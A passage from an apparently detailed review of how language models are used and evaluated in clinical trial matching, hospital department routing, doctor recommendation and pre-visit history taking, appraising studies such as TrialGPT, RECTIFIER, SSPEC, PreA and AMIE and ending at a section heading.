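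Coordinators next check the program's list. In many workflows they read only the records the program flagged, so they can remove false alarms but cannot find the patients it missed. To find such patients, someone would also have to read a sample of the rejected records. Someone then contacts the patient, explains the trial and asks for consent. Formal screening with new tests follows, and Kern reports that about a quarter of the cancer patients who reach this stage are found ineligible.

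### General models and fine-tuned ones

The first LLM matching systems gave a general model the patient's record and the trial's criteria and asked whether the patient qualified. AJMC's *LLMs Show Promise, but Challenges Remain in Improving Inefficient Clinical Trial Screening* (2025) reported that GPT-4 did this better than GPT-3.5, but was slower and more expensive and still needed human oversight. *Evaluating the potential of ChatGPT for patient identification* tested ChatGPT-4.0 on 124 cases that breast cancer specialists had discussed at team meetings. The model was good at recognising patients who did not qualify, with a specificity of 83.2% to 95.7%. Its sensitivity ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the trial, and it was useless for trials of treatment before surgery. Individual doctors were also uneven, but together they identified 18 of the 19 suitable patients.

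TrialGPT, which researchers at the US National Institutes of Health published in 2024, divided the work into retrieval, matching and ranking. It took a short case description and searched ClinicalTrials.gov for suitable trials. In a user study it cut screening time by 42.6%, though *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* notes that nobody has shown the same saving in routine work. The original version sent its text to a commercial model over the internet, which many hospitals do not allow for patient records.

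One way round this is to run a smaller model on the hospital's own computers and fine-tune it for the task. Abdallah, Nakken and colleagues (2025) did this with openly available models in *TrialMatchAI*. Their system uses keyword and embedding searches to pick several hundred candidates from more than 26,000 trials. A small fine-tuned model, based on Google's Gemma, reorders the candidates by how relevant their criteria are to the patient. A larger one, based on Microsoft's Phi-4, then reasons through each criterion and writes a short justification.

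On two public sets of invented cases, TrialMatchAI's search step found over 90% of the relevant trials while keeping only about 3% of the total. Its final lists were about as good as TrialGPT's, even though it uses much smaller models, which a hospital can run itself. On average, 68.7% of TrialMatchAI's first ten suggestions were suitable, compared with 66.9% for TrialGPT. TrialGPT scored slightly higher (0.728 against 0.723) on a measure that also takes into account how near the top the best trials are placed. The two teams averaged their results over different collections of cases, so these small differences mean little.

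Abdallah and colleagues also tested the system on 52 real cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and 92% had at least one relevant trial among their first 20 suggestions. That is an easy standard to meet, since a doctor might still have to read through 19 unsuitable trials to find the relevant one. Another test, on 100 invented "ideal candidates", was even easier because GPT-4o-mini had written each patient's profile from the criteria of the trial to be found. The right trial came first or second in 95 cases.

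In the 2026 Mayo Clinic system, the LLM turns the retrieved passages into embeddings rather than writing a judgement, and a small conventional classifier uses them to predict whether the patient fits the trial. This takes little compute, but it gives the coordinator no written reason to check. Li and colleagues found that the general model worked reasonably well on structured data, such as diagnosis codes and prescriptions, without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly improved results on doctors' notes, both alone and combined with structured data.

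However, when the researchers left one of the five trials out of the training data, the fine-tuned system's performance on that trial fell sharply. It recovered steadily as they put the trial's patients back in. This is a serious weakness because a hospital starting to recruit for a new trial has no such patients to train on, and that is when it most needs help. The San Antonio team used Mistral 7B, the same small model that the Mayo researchers mainly relied on, but gave it the criteria as text and did no fine-tuning. That approach needs no past patients, though Syed and colleagues list the lack of specialised training as a limitation.

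Most of these systems, including TrialGPT, TrialMatchAI and PRISM (a commercial system for cancer centres), were built and tested mainly on English-language records, so they may be less accurate at hospitals that keep records in other languages.

### The San Antonio figures, and a rarer kind of patient

Syed and colleagues tested how well their adapted version of TrialGPT matched patients to a trial for people with psychosis caused by Alzheimer's disease. They ran it on all 149 patients that one specialist had seen in a year, over 308 visits. Two reviewers independently decided whether each patient qualified, and the specialist, who also led the trial, settled their disagreements. The researchers report the full counts, so we can estimate how the program would perform elsewhere. The right-hand column of the table applies its sensitivity and specificity to a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients,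 1% of whom are eligible.

| | San Antonio | 10,000 patients, 1% eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible and flagged | 9 | 82 |
| Eligible but missed | 2 | 18 |
| Ineligible but flagged | 3 | 218 |
| Correctly excluded | 135 | 9,682 |
| Sensitivity | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Specificity | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 75.0% | about 27% |

In San Antonio, three of every four flagged patients were eligible. The specialist's patients were already a selected group, in which 11 of 149, or about 7%, qualified. In the larger group, roughly one in four flagged patients would be eligible, because the tool would flag 82 eligible people and about 218 ineligible ones (2.2% of 9,900).

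The 27% predictive value is uncertain because the study had so few patients. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 93.8% to 99.3%, which gives a predictive value between about 12% and 54% in the same calculation. Specificity could also be higher in a general hospital, where many patients have no sign of dementia and would be easier to exclude than a dementia specialist's patients. Two of the three false positives in San Antonio were patients with Lewy body disease, which can look much like Alzheimer's disease with psychosis.

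The two missed patients had scored about 1.7, just under the cut-off of 2. Lowering the cut-off would have caught them, but a cut-off chosen after seeing the results would make the program look better than it is. Any new cut-off would need testing on other patients.

The study also compared the program with an ordinary trial screener, using the 55 patients whom the program had scored at least 1. The screener found 4 of the 11 eligible patients and wrongly flagged one other, while the program found 9 and wrongly flagged three. Choosing patients by the program's own scores could have excluded eligible people with very low scores, but all 11 were in the group. The bigger weakness is the small sample, which covered one screener's decisions at one site, for one trial with an unusual set of criteria.

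Manual review took about 20 minutes per patient, or roughly 50 hours for all 149, while setting up the program took about four hours of staff time. Syed and colleagues left the model's running time out of this comparison, and checking the 12 flagged patients at the usual pace would add another four hours. They calculated their projected saving for large groups from these estimates, since nobody timed the whole workflow.

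### Faster screening and higher enrolment

A program can save staff time without increasing trial enrollment, and it can find more eligible patients who then decline to take part. Three randomized trials help separate these effects.

Parikh, Kolla and Beothy (*Nature Communications*, 2026) used the stored records of 355 people with lung or colorectal cancer to compare research staff working alone with staff helped by a language model. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to screening with an LLM tool called RECTIFIER. *JAMA* published the results in 2025, and Mass General Brigham described them in *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*. Mazor and colleagues randomized 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, also in Boston, and emailed the doctors of some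 of them about possible trials.

| Trial | Screening, with AI against without | Enrolment, with AI against without |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | Accuracy 76.5% against 71.1%; 37.4 against 37.8 minutes per chart | Not measured |
| Mass General Brigham | 458 against 284 eligible patients found in a set period | 35 against 19 patients |
| Mazor and colleagues | Not compared | 2.20% against 2.03% of patients |

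Parikh and colleagues designed their trial to test whether staff using AI were no less accurate than staff working alone, and found that staff using AI were more accurate on average. The results differed widely between criteria. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*, the lead researcher reports 91% accuracy with AI for biomarkers (test results that show, for example, which mutations a tumour has), against 81% without. For performance status, a doctor's rating of how well a patient manages daily life, AI made the staff less accurate.

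Where the model was badly wrong, staff who used it did worse than staff without it, an effect called automation bias. Staff also sometimes rejected correct suggestions, and in those areas staff using the AI did worse than the AI alone. Overall, the AI alone was less accurate than the staff, according to Winship, where Parikh works. This tool therefore needs a human check, which took up whatever time the tool had saved. Parikh says staff spent less time looking for information but more time verifying the AI's answers.

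An earlier randomized study by Guido and colleagues found that AI substantially reduced the time for cancer prescreening. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) cites that study as evidence that such teams save time, but the 355-chart trial gives good reason not to assume so. Parikh estimates that a busy cancer centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week with the tool's help. This is still a projection, because the trial used old records and offered nobody a place in a study. The software company Mendel.ai paid for the research, and Winship says the company had no role in the design or analysis.

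Some non-randomized results on screening time look much better. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a system that Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues evaluated in 3,804 patients. Median screening time fell from about 120 minutes to about 30, including clinician review. Oncologists confirmed about three quarters of the patient-trial pairs the system suggested. The evaluation did not measure whether patients benefited.

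The strongest evidence for an effect on enrolment comes from RECTIFIER, which retrieves passages from a patient's notes and answers a question about each criterion. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in an earlier test on 13 criteria, RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. In the randomized trial, staff quickly reviewed the charts of patients RECTIFIER had marked as eligible. Other employees then phoned the patients without knowing which method had selected them, so they could not try harder with one group.

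Staff using the tool found eligible patients at a higher rate than staff screening manually (20.4% against 12.7%), according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination*. These percentages match the counts only if they are shares of everyone assigned to each group. Because staff had a fixed amount of time, the gap probably reflects speed as well as accuracy, and the manual team might have found some of the remaining patients with more time. Speed still matters to a trial that needs to finish recruiting, and the lead researcher, Ozan Unlu, said that AI could almost halve recruitment time.

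The difference in enrolment comes from just 16 patients. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, the enrolment rate was 1.8 times as high with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.05 to 3.2, so the true effect could be small. The researchers found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity among the 54 patients who enrolled, but with so few patients they could have detected only very large ones. Unlu and two colleagues reported that they had recently acquired shares in a company called AIwithCare.

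The trial at Dana-Farber was by far the largest, but it tested only part of the matching process. Mazor and colleagues name no LLM and used two models that they had trained for single tasks on the text of scan reports. One detected that a cancer had got worse, and the other predicted that the patient would start a new treatment within 30 days. An older program, MatchMiner, then looked up trials that fitted the genetic profile of the tumour. None of these programs checked the rest of the eligibility criteria. People often cite the trial more broadly, as evidence about AI matching. Kern does so, and Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, describe it as a test of near-expert matching that produced no extra enrolments.

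The team had good reason to focus on timing, since most cancer patients can join a trial only when they need a new treatment. The models predicted treatment changes fairly well, and in about 83% of survey responses the doctors agreed that the patient was likely to change treatment or already had. But enrolment hardly changed, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.25 percentage points to a gain of 0.58. Only about 2% of the comparison group enrolled, so even the top of that range would be a relative gain of less than a third, well below the near-doubling in Boston's heart-failure trial.

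Dilution is part of the explanation, because the team sent emails about only 1,102 of the 13,802 patients in the AI group. But enrolment was also about the same among patients the models identified as ready for a trial, at 18.05% with emails and 18.50% without.

Kern attributes the result largely to unsuitable notifications, since staff rejected 23.2% of them. The study's design makes this explanation doubtful. A research assistant checked the emails for only half of the AI group, and withheld 269 of 1,158, mostly because the patient had uncontrolled brain tumours or no measurable disease. The other half's emails all went out unchecked. If unsuitable emails had been the main obstacle, enrolment should have been higher in the half whose emails were checked, but it did not differ between the two. Kern also gives a single figure for the models' performance that does not match those in the original.

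Mazor and colleagues suggest that many of the oncologists already knew which trials were open in their own specialty. They think the emails might do more for doctors outside a large academic centre. Delay may also have mattered, because the emails arrived 48 to 72 hours after a scan, when some patients had already started another treatment.

Researchers disagree about why so few patients enrol. Kern argues that the main barrier is finding eligible patients in time, and points out that 55% to 80% of cancer patients who are invited to a suitable trial agree to join. Yaacov and colleagues, who run trials at a cancer centre in Jerusalem and build matching tools, think that finding patients is no longer the main barrier. After a match, a doctor has to raise the trial during a 15- to 20-minute appointment, although explaining it properly usually takes 60 to 90 minutes. The patient may live too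 far away, fear being assigned to the comparison treatment, or prefer to spend the time at home.

The heart-failure trial partly supports both arguments. More patients enrolled with AI because it found more eligible people, but the share of eligible people who enrolled was low either way, at about 8% with AI (35 of 458) and 7% without it (19 of 284). A program therefore seems most likely to raise enrolment where nobody has time to search the records, and least likely to where specialists already know the trials. The two Boston trials can't settle this, because they also differed in the disease, the type of AI and the kind of study patients were asked to join.

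### Trial matching in hospitals

Hospitals have started to use these systems without waiting for more trials. Mount Sinai, a New York health system, has introduced PRISM for cancer patients at all its sites. PRISM is made by the company Triomics and runs on OncoLLM, the company's language model for cancer care. Triomics's customers also include Memorial Sloan Kettering, MD Anderson, Yale Cancer Center and large community practices such as Texas Oncology, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Startup Triomics Gets Funding to Expand Oncology AI Platform*.

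Mount Sinai's main argument is that the program could widen access to trials. Trial places have tended to go to patients at its flagship hospital, and a program that reads every patient's record could give those in Queens or Brooklyn the same chance. Mount Sinai has not yet reported whether this happens, but it plans to evaluate the results and publish them. The published evidence on PRISM is retrospective. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports 63% accuracy on single criteria and a 35-fold reduction in cost. Triomics may well have improved the product since then, but 63% is low for a tool that has to get many criteria right for each patient.

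Qian's paper in *JMIR AI* proposes a framework for how hospitals should organise such work. It draws on earlier research rather than a study of a working system, and offers six propositions for others to test. One of its main concerns is where the model runs. A commercial model on the internet is easy to replace with another, but using it sends patient data outside the hospital and makes the hospital dependent on the vendor. A local model keeps the data inside but costs more to set up and may fit only one hospital's records. Syed and colleagues ran their model locally, processing all their notes on four graphics processors in San Antonio under the supervision of an ethics board.

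Keeping the model inside the hospital still leaves some privacy risk, because TrialTriage emails case descriptions to the investigator. Kern used only invented patients, and says that before using real ones, a hospital would have to protect the email channel and decide how long the system may keep the data.

Qian also argues that the effort of checking a model's work can cancel out the effort it saves, and the 355-chart trial is an example. How people check may matter too. In a review of 52 studies that Qian cites, clinicians working with AI did better when they considered its answer alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. MSK's version of the Triomics product gives an itemised reason for each match, with links to the source text, so staff can check the record itself.

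Patients may hear little about prescreening, which happens before anyone contacts them. In the Dana-Farber trial, the ethics board waived consent because the risk was minimal, and the emails went to doctors, so patients would learn of a match only if their doctor mentioned it. In the heart-failure trial, the people who phoned patients didn't know whether a program had selected them. Mount Sinai's announcement says the tool will free clinicians for "meaningful conversations" with patients, but not whether clinicians will explain that an AI system has read the records. If Joan gets a call about a heart-failure study while she is still waiting for her ultrasound, she may reasonably ask how the caller knew about her heart.

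LLMs could also help patients after they are matched to a trial. Yaacov and colleagues suggest that LLMs give patients a readable summary of the trial, a schedule of expected visits and a plain comparison with standard care to prepare them for the consent discussion. Qian mentions research in which LLMs wrote educational material about particular trials. Neither paper reports testing whether such material helps patients decide.

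Patients can also search ClinicalTrials.gov themselves, and a program that looks for trials for one patient could in principle work from that person's own description. The published tests of TrialGPT and TrialMatchAI do not show how well this would work, because they used clinical records or case descriptions written like a doctor's notes. Bean and colleagues found that people often left out important symptoms when describing a case to a chatbot. A patient looking for a trial would also need to know details such as the stage of a tumour, its mutations and the exact names and dates of earlier treatments.

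## Directing patients to the right department or service

A program that matches patients to trials may have to search thousands of studies. One that directs patients at a hospital's front desk has far fewer options, perhaps 25 or 45 departments, a few levels of urgency and a list of local services. But patients usually follow its recommendation, so a patient sent to the wrong specialist has to join another queue, and one with an emergency may lose critical hours.

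Many patients in China choose a department themselves. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of how patients there use LLMs over time, reports that LLMs partly fill in for missing primary care.

### One complaint, from first message to department

*Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of a 57-year-old man whose heart pounds when he is active. Suppose he starts by telling a hospital's chatbot only what is in the first row of the table. The medical details come from his record, but the percentages are invented.

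| What the program knows | Cardiology | Endocrinology (hormones) | Respiratory medicine | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His heart races and he gets out of breath | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.5 bits |
| He also sweats, has lost 2 kg in a month and has lumps in his thyroid gland | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1 bit |
| A heart tracing showed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0.47 bits |

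The program first checks for an emergency by asking about chest pain and dizziness, and he has neither. Its next question should help distinguish between the three departments. Asking about weight loss is useful because an overactive thyroid can cause both weight loss and a racing heart. Asking about tiredness would help less, since heart, lung and thyroid disease can all cause it. After his answer, two departments are still equally likely, so the program asks whether he has had a heart tracing. The result points to cardiology. The program should send him there and report his weight loss and thyroid lumps, because the cardiologist will want to test his thyroid.

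The last column is the entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each department. It is zero when the program is certain and rises as the probabilities become more even. Liu and colleagues call the fall in entropy after an answer "information gain". Here it is 0.5 bits for the first answer and 0.53 for the second. But a program can become more certain without becoming more accurate. In the researchers' tests, GPT-3.5's uncertainty fell sharply while its accuracy stayed poor, and GPT-5 gained accuracy with smaller falls in uncertainty.

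The best place to send a patient depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on which option is most likely to be right. Suppose that missing an emergency is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the emergency department. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, the trip is worthwhile when 50 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/51 (about 2%). Someone at the hospital has to choose the 50-to-1 ratio, since it is a judgement about harm.

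### SSPEC, a chatbot at the reception desk

Trials of hospital routing begin with SSPEC (site-specific prompt engineering chatbot), which Wan, Huang and colleagues describe in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024). They built it from 35,418 recorded conversations between patients and nurses at ten reception sites in Wuhan and Shenzhen. Only a third of the conversations were about which department to visit. 43% were about administrative matters, such as where to print an invoice, and most of the rest were simple health questions.

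The team prompted the model to act as a nurse at the first-floor consultation desk and included sample answers in the prompt. They also gave it local facts from the recordings, such as where each department is, when it opens and which patients it accepts. For instance, children under 14 go to paediatrics, and patients with influenza A go to the fever clinic. The team then fine-tuned the model on example dialogues.

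The local facts made by far the biggest difference to accuracy. Evaluators rated the factual accuracy of SSPEC's answers at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for nurses. SSPEC scored 4.08 without fine-tuning, but 1.98 without the local facts. A version that used the hospital's official handbook instead of facts from the recordings scored 2.74. The handbook included much that patients at a reception desk rarely need, such as a request to take care of public property. A hospital that buys a reception chatbot will therefore probably have to collect local facts itself and keep them up to date.

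SSPEC resolved 68.0% of queries within two rounds of question and answer, compared with 50.5% for nurses, partly because its longer answers covered the patient's likely next question. When a patient had booked the wrong appointment, the nurse asked which department it was for, while SSPEC immediately explained where to change it and which documents to bring. Fewer rounds help with a query like that, but a patient with an ambiguous complaint may need the extra question.

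The randomized trial took place at one Shenzhen hospital, and its analysis included 2,164 patients. The protocol admitted only people aged 20 to 60, which excludes many of a hospital's usual patients. One group spoke to SSPEC through a microphone and heard its answers read aloud, and a nurse stepped in only when an alert system flagged an answer. The other group spoke to a nurse face to face.

| Outcome | SSPEC with nurse backup | Nurse alone |
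|---|---|---|
| Patient satisfaction (primary endpoint) | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Conversations with repeated questions and answers | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Conversations with negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Completeness | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Empathy | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Safety | 4.03 | 4.00 |

All scores are out of 5. The differences in accuracy and safety were not statistically significant, either overall or among the 828 patients who asked about a department. Patients preferred SSPEC's answers to those questions too (3.95 against 3.38).

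The trial showed that SSPEC improved the conversation, but it did not check whether patients reached the right department. Patients also knew whether they were talking to a machine. Twenty nurses switched between the groups every four hours, and *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, notes that the analysis apparently did not account for differences between nurses or shifts. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than reported.

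One of SSPEC's worst answers was about a wheezing child who had suddenly started struggling to breathe. The nurse sent the family directly to the emergency department and offered to warn the staff there. SSPEC sent them to paediatrics on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end. Its local information included both a rule for emergencies and a rule that children go to paediatrics, and it seems to have prioritised the wrong one.

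### Whether more questions improve the choice

Tao and colleagues' later, broader randomized trial of the PreA chatbot in China covered 24 medical specialties. Its main outcomes were consultation length, coordination of care and ease of communication, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot can choose the right department. The more direct evidence comes from old records and simulated patients.

Liu and colleagues had an LLM play patients from 860 Chinese medical records, while 22 other models questioned them and chose a department. Two doctors had agreed on the right department for each record. With 45 departments to choose from, GPT-5 was right 65.8% of the time at the start and 73.1% after five more turns. With a smaller hospital's list of 25 departments, it reached 81.6% on the same patients. An accuracy figure from one hospital may therefore not apply to another that divides its departments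 differently.

The paper concludes that LLMs are useful mainly because they ask good questions. That holds for the stronger models, but nine of the 22 were less accurate at the end of the conversation than at the start, at least with the longer list. DeepSeek-v3, for example, fell from 59.3% to 55.1%. The paper also says that the best models are far behind nurses, although in its results GPT-5 scored slightly higher than the nurses (69.1%) and lower than the doctors (82.1%). The human comparison included only six people and 30 sampled cases, so it is a rough guide at best.

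Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, got a much worse result for urgency. They tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on conversations between emergency nurses and patients. Each model chose one of five urgency levels at five points, seeing more of the conversation each time. The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, with bigger errors counting for more. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. They all did worse with the conversations, and seeing more of a conversation did not significantly improve their scores.

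The models based their decisions on the first four turns, which contained the main complaint. Deleting those turns changed the scores, but deleting later ones made almost no difference. GPT-5.5 and Claude could list the warning signs in the later turns when asked, so the models apparently could identify this information but didn't use it. In another test, on 50 conversations, the models and three emergency clinicians could each decide when they had enough information. The clinicians tended to wait longer and scored 0.89 to 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30.

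The two studies tested different tasks, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues let the models choose the questions and then pick a department, which can often be inferred from the part of the body involved. Srirag and colleagues gave the models a nurse's questions and asked them to judge urgency, which can depend on how several details combine. Most of the conversations in both studies were artificial, though the 50 that clinicians wrote for Srirag and colleagues produced a similar pattern. A hospital should therefore test a chatbot's choice of department and its judgement of urgency separately.

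Having the program follow a fixed sequence of questions can help ensure that later answers affect the result. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) uses flowcharts from the American Medical Association. One LLM component finds the right chart, another matches the patient's reply to a branch, and a third conducts the conversation. The paper recommends moving to the next step only when the patient has clearly answered the current question.

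### Choosing a specialist

Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, tested several Claude models on 2,000 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, a database of US hospital records. For each case, a model named three specialties that might treat the patient. Using only symptoms and basic personal details, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct specialty in 88.05% of cases. Adding measurements such as temperature and blood pressure raised this only to 88.55%. Without those measurements, the model chose the exact urgency level in only 62.2% of cases.

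The records did not show which specialist each patient should have seen, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the answer key from the final diagnoses. The same model got the best score. Four clinicians checked a sample and on average rated 81.5% of the answers fully correct, though individual figures ranged from 69% to 94%. The symptoms also came from doctors' notes rather than patients' own accounts, and a patient who gets three suggestions still has to choose one.

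Rare diseases are a harder test because their symptoms often involve several organs and patients may see many doctors before the illness is recognised. In *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 629 cases and a list of 30 specialties. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose an acceptable specialty 71.4% of the time.

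This is less impressive than it sounds, because many cases had several acceptable answers and some specialties were very common. In the largest of the five collections, neurology was acceptable for 230 of 330 patients. Always choosing the most common specialty in each collection would have been right for 432 of the 629 cases, or 68.7%. The models had no way of knowing those proportions, but the comparison shows that the overall score is weak evidence of their medical judgement.

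The 78 cases taken from published reports were more varied, and no specialty was acceptable for more than a third of them. The models' choices were acceptable in an average of 59.8% of these cases, compared with 49.1% for three nurses and 45.7% for three people without medical training. LLMs may therefore help reception staff with unusual illnesses, even though about two in five of the models' choices were wrong.

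### Recommending a doctor, and who pays

Once patients know which specialty they need, they may ask a chatbot to recommend a particular doctor. In a January 2026 survey by the market research company EMARKETER, 28% of people who used AI for health information used it to look for places to get care.

Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, studied what influences AI models' recommendations of doctors. They wrote profiles of invented family doctors, varying each detail randomly and independently. Seven models repeatedly chose one doctor from a list of five, giving 40,068 usable responses. If the models chose at random, each listed doctor would have a 20% chance of being picked.

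| Change to the doctor's profile | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Patient rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.4 percentage points |
| Fee of $190 instead of $90 | −20.0 |
| 400 reviews instead of 12 | +8.4 |
| Last on the list instead of first | −6.2 |
| Female name instead of male | +2.5 |
| Link to a university hospital | +0.3 (not significant) |

Ratings and fees are reasonable to consider, though patient ratings don't measure medical skill. A doctor's place on the list should not matter, and the models mentioned it in no more than 4% of their reasons. They almost never mentioned gender or ethnicity, although doctors with Hispanic and South Asian names also had an advantage of nearly three points over those with white names. The effects of names are less certain, because results also differed between individual names within the same group. Patients who ask a chatbot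 to explain its recommendation may therefore get an incomplete answer.

Six of the seven models were small open models and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini, so current products may behave differently. In a small pilot with four newer Claude models, high ratings and low fees again had large effects.

Commercial arrangements can also affect which doctors a patient sees. Zocdoc, a US appointment-booking company, has connected its service to Google's Gemini app. Doctors listed on Zocdoc automatically become bookable through Gemini if they have free appointments, and they pay Zocdoc's standard booking fee when a patient finds them this way. Patients using this route can book only from Zocdoc's list, which may leave out suitable doctors nearby. A booking fee is different from a payment for a higher place on the list, which Gillani and Baig did not test. But their results suggest that if a company sold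 the top places on a list used by a model, some patients would get a different recommendation without learning why.

Advertising is moving into AI search as well. IQVIA's *AI advertising is coming to healthcare* (2026) urges healthcare organisations to prepare for it or risk losing visibility to competitors. IQVIA was writing for healthcare marketers, so this is better evidence of industry interest than of effects on patients.

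### Food, housing and transport

Some patients need a service outside the hospital. A baby may miss check-ups because the family has no car, which a referral to another clinic will not solve. Sezgin, Clarkson and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-based chatbot to support health-related social needs*, describe a planned test of DAPHNE, a chatbot for parents and other caregivers of young children. The chatbot covers food, housing, transport and money problems.

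Caregivers describe the problem in their own words, and an LLM assigns it to one of the four categories. For example, "I can't get to the clinic" counts as a transport need. The program then searches a database of community services. Violence at home, a mental health crisis, an eviction or an urgent lack of food triggers escalation to professional or emergency help.

The pilot trial will randomly assign 100 caregivers at Nationwide Children's Hospital clinics in Ohio to usual care with or without DAPHNE for six months. All must already report at least one unmet need and be able to complete surveys in English. The trial has no results yet. Its main outcomes are whether the study is practical and whether caregivers find the chatbot acceptable and easy to use. The researchers will also record missed appointments, emergency visits and caregivers' stress, but with only 50 people in each group,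 they are unlikely to detect modest effects.

Even a correct match may not get a family any help. Sezgin and colleagues note that many services have complicated eligibility rules or limited places, and that caregivers may lack the time or transport to use them. The planned larger trial would therefore need to record whether families actually received the food, housing or transport that the chatbot suggested.

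## Taking the history before the appointment

A specialist may know almost nothing about a patient before the visit. At the two hospitals in western China where Tao and colleagues tested PreA, the routine pre-visit report gave only age and sex, and consultations averaged less than four and a half minutes. A chatbot that interviews the patient beforehand can give the doctor a history to start from, if it finds out why the patient came.

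Doctors often miss part of the chief complaint, the main symptom or worry behind a visit. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, cite a study of 6,722 emergency patients in which patients and doctors described it differently in 32.6% of cases. Patients reported a median of two symptoms, and doctors reported one. A doctor may have good reason to put the more dangerous problem first, but the patient's other concern can then be left out of the record.

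### How the model chooses its next question

Without further instructions, an LLM tends to ask whatever follows naturally from the last answer. In an interviewing system, the model keeps notes that the patient does not see. After each answer it updates a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing facts, and uses all three to choose the next question. The table shows invented notes for Joan Pryce.

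| Joan's answer | Added to the summary | Possible causes | Still missing | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I get out of breath on the stairs" | Breathless on stairs for three weeks, has type 2 diabetes | Heart failure, lung disease, anaemia | Chest pain, breathing at rest, medicines | "Any chest pain, or trouble breathing when you rest or lie down?" |
| "No pain, but I need three pillows to sleep now" | Breathless lying flat, no chest pain | Heart failure now the most likely | Medicines | "Which medicines do you take, and have you stopped any?" |
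| "I stopped the water tablets, they made me dizzy" | Stopped water tablets because of dizziness | Heart failure, perhaps worse without the tablets | Date she stopped, other concerns | "When did you stop, and is there something else you want to discuss?" |

Medicines stay on the list of missing facts until Joan has answered, which makes the question harder to skip than it was for the models Hua and colleagues tested. Joan's second answer might also mean she needs care sooner. Sorin and Klang argue that a system should report such a symptom to staff immediately, not after the interview.

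The wording of a question can matter too. Sorin and Klang describe a study of 224 patients and 20 family doctors that compared two ways of inviting further concerns. Doctors who asked whether there was "something else" left fewer concerns unaddressed than in their earlier visits, and the visits did not get longer. The review recommends asking about other concerns before discussing the first in detail, because a patient may begin with whichever problem is easiest to describe.

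The notes can help the model decide when to stop asking questions, but its confidence is a poor guide. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gives each possible diagnosis a probability and revises the list during the conversation. Researchers compared these lists with the final diagnoses of patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong. In the successful conversations, the list was much better from the first turn and improved with more questions, while in the unsuccessful ones it did not improve. Another Google model scored the lists, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But if the pattern is real, an interview that ends as soon as the model is confident will often end with the wrong diagnosis. Doctors make a similar mistake, known as premature closure, when they settle on a diagnosis too early.

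### What the doctor receives

PreA's conversation has two stages. In the inquiry stage, the patient or a caregiver answers questions by voice or text on a phone. The developers aimed for eight to ten turns because patients and staff had said a longer interview would not fit into a busy clinic. In the conclusion stage, PreA gives one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each. Tao and colleagues included the evidence against a diagnosis partly to stop doctors from fixating on the first suggestion.

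PreA then writes a referral report covering the chief complaint, symptoms, medical history and family history. The report also suggests diagnoses, tests and treatment. The researchers had specialists read it on the patient's phone so that nobody could paste it into the medical notes.

AMIE divides its conversation into phases and uses its working notes to decide when to move on. It takes the history, presents possible diagnoses, and closes with next steps, worded as topics the doctor may want to discuss. In Boston, the doctor received a summary and the full transcript. AMIE also wrote a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up, which the researchers kept for their own analysis and did not show to patients or their doctors.

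| | PreA | AMIE in Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Time of interview | Shortly before the visit | Up to five days before the visit |
| Device | Patient's phone | Laptop or desktop computer |
| Input | Voice or text | Text |
| Doctor receives | Structured report | Summary and transcript |
| Diagnoses in what the doctor receives | Yes | Yes |
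| Treatment advice in what the doctor receives | Yes | No full plan |

Tao and colleagues co-designed PreA with the kinds of people who would use it. They asked 120 patients and caregivers, 36 community health workers, 38 nurses and 15 physicians to try to provoke harmful, biased or unsuitable answers, and revised PreA's instructions in response. Primary care doctors suggested which questions would yield the most information, which roughly halved the length of the interview in pilot tests. In a second round, an LLM played 300 invented patients, including some who had trouble understanding health information.

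### The PreA trial

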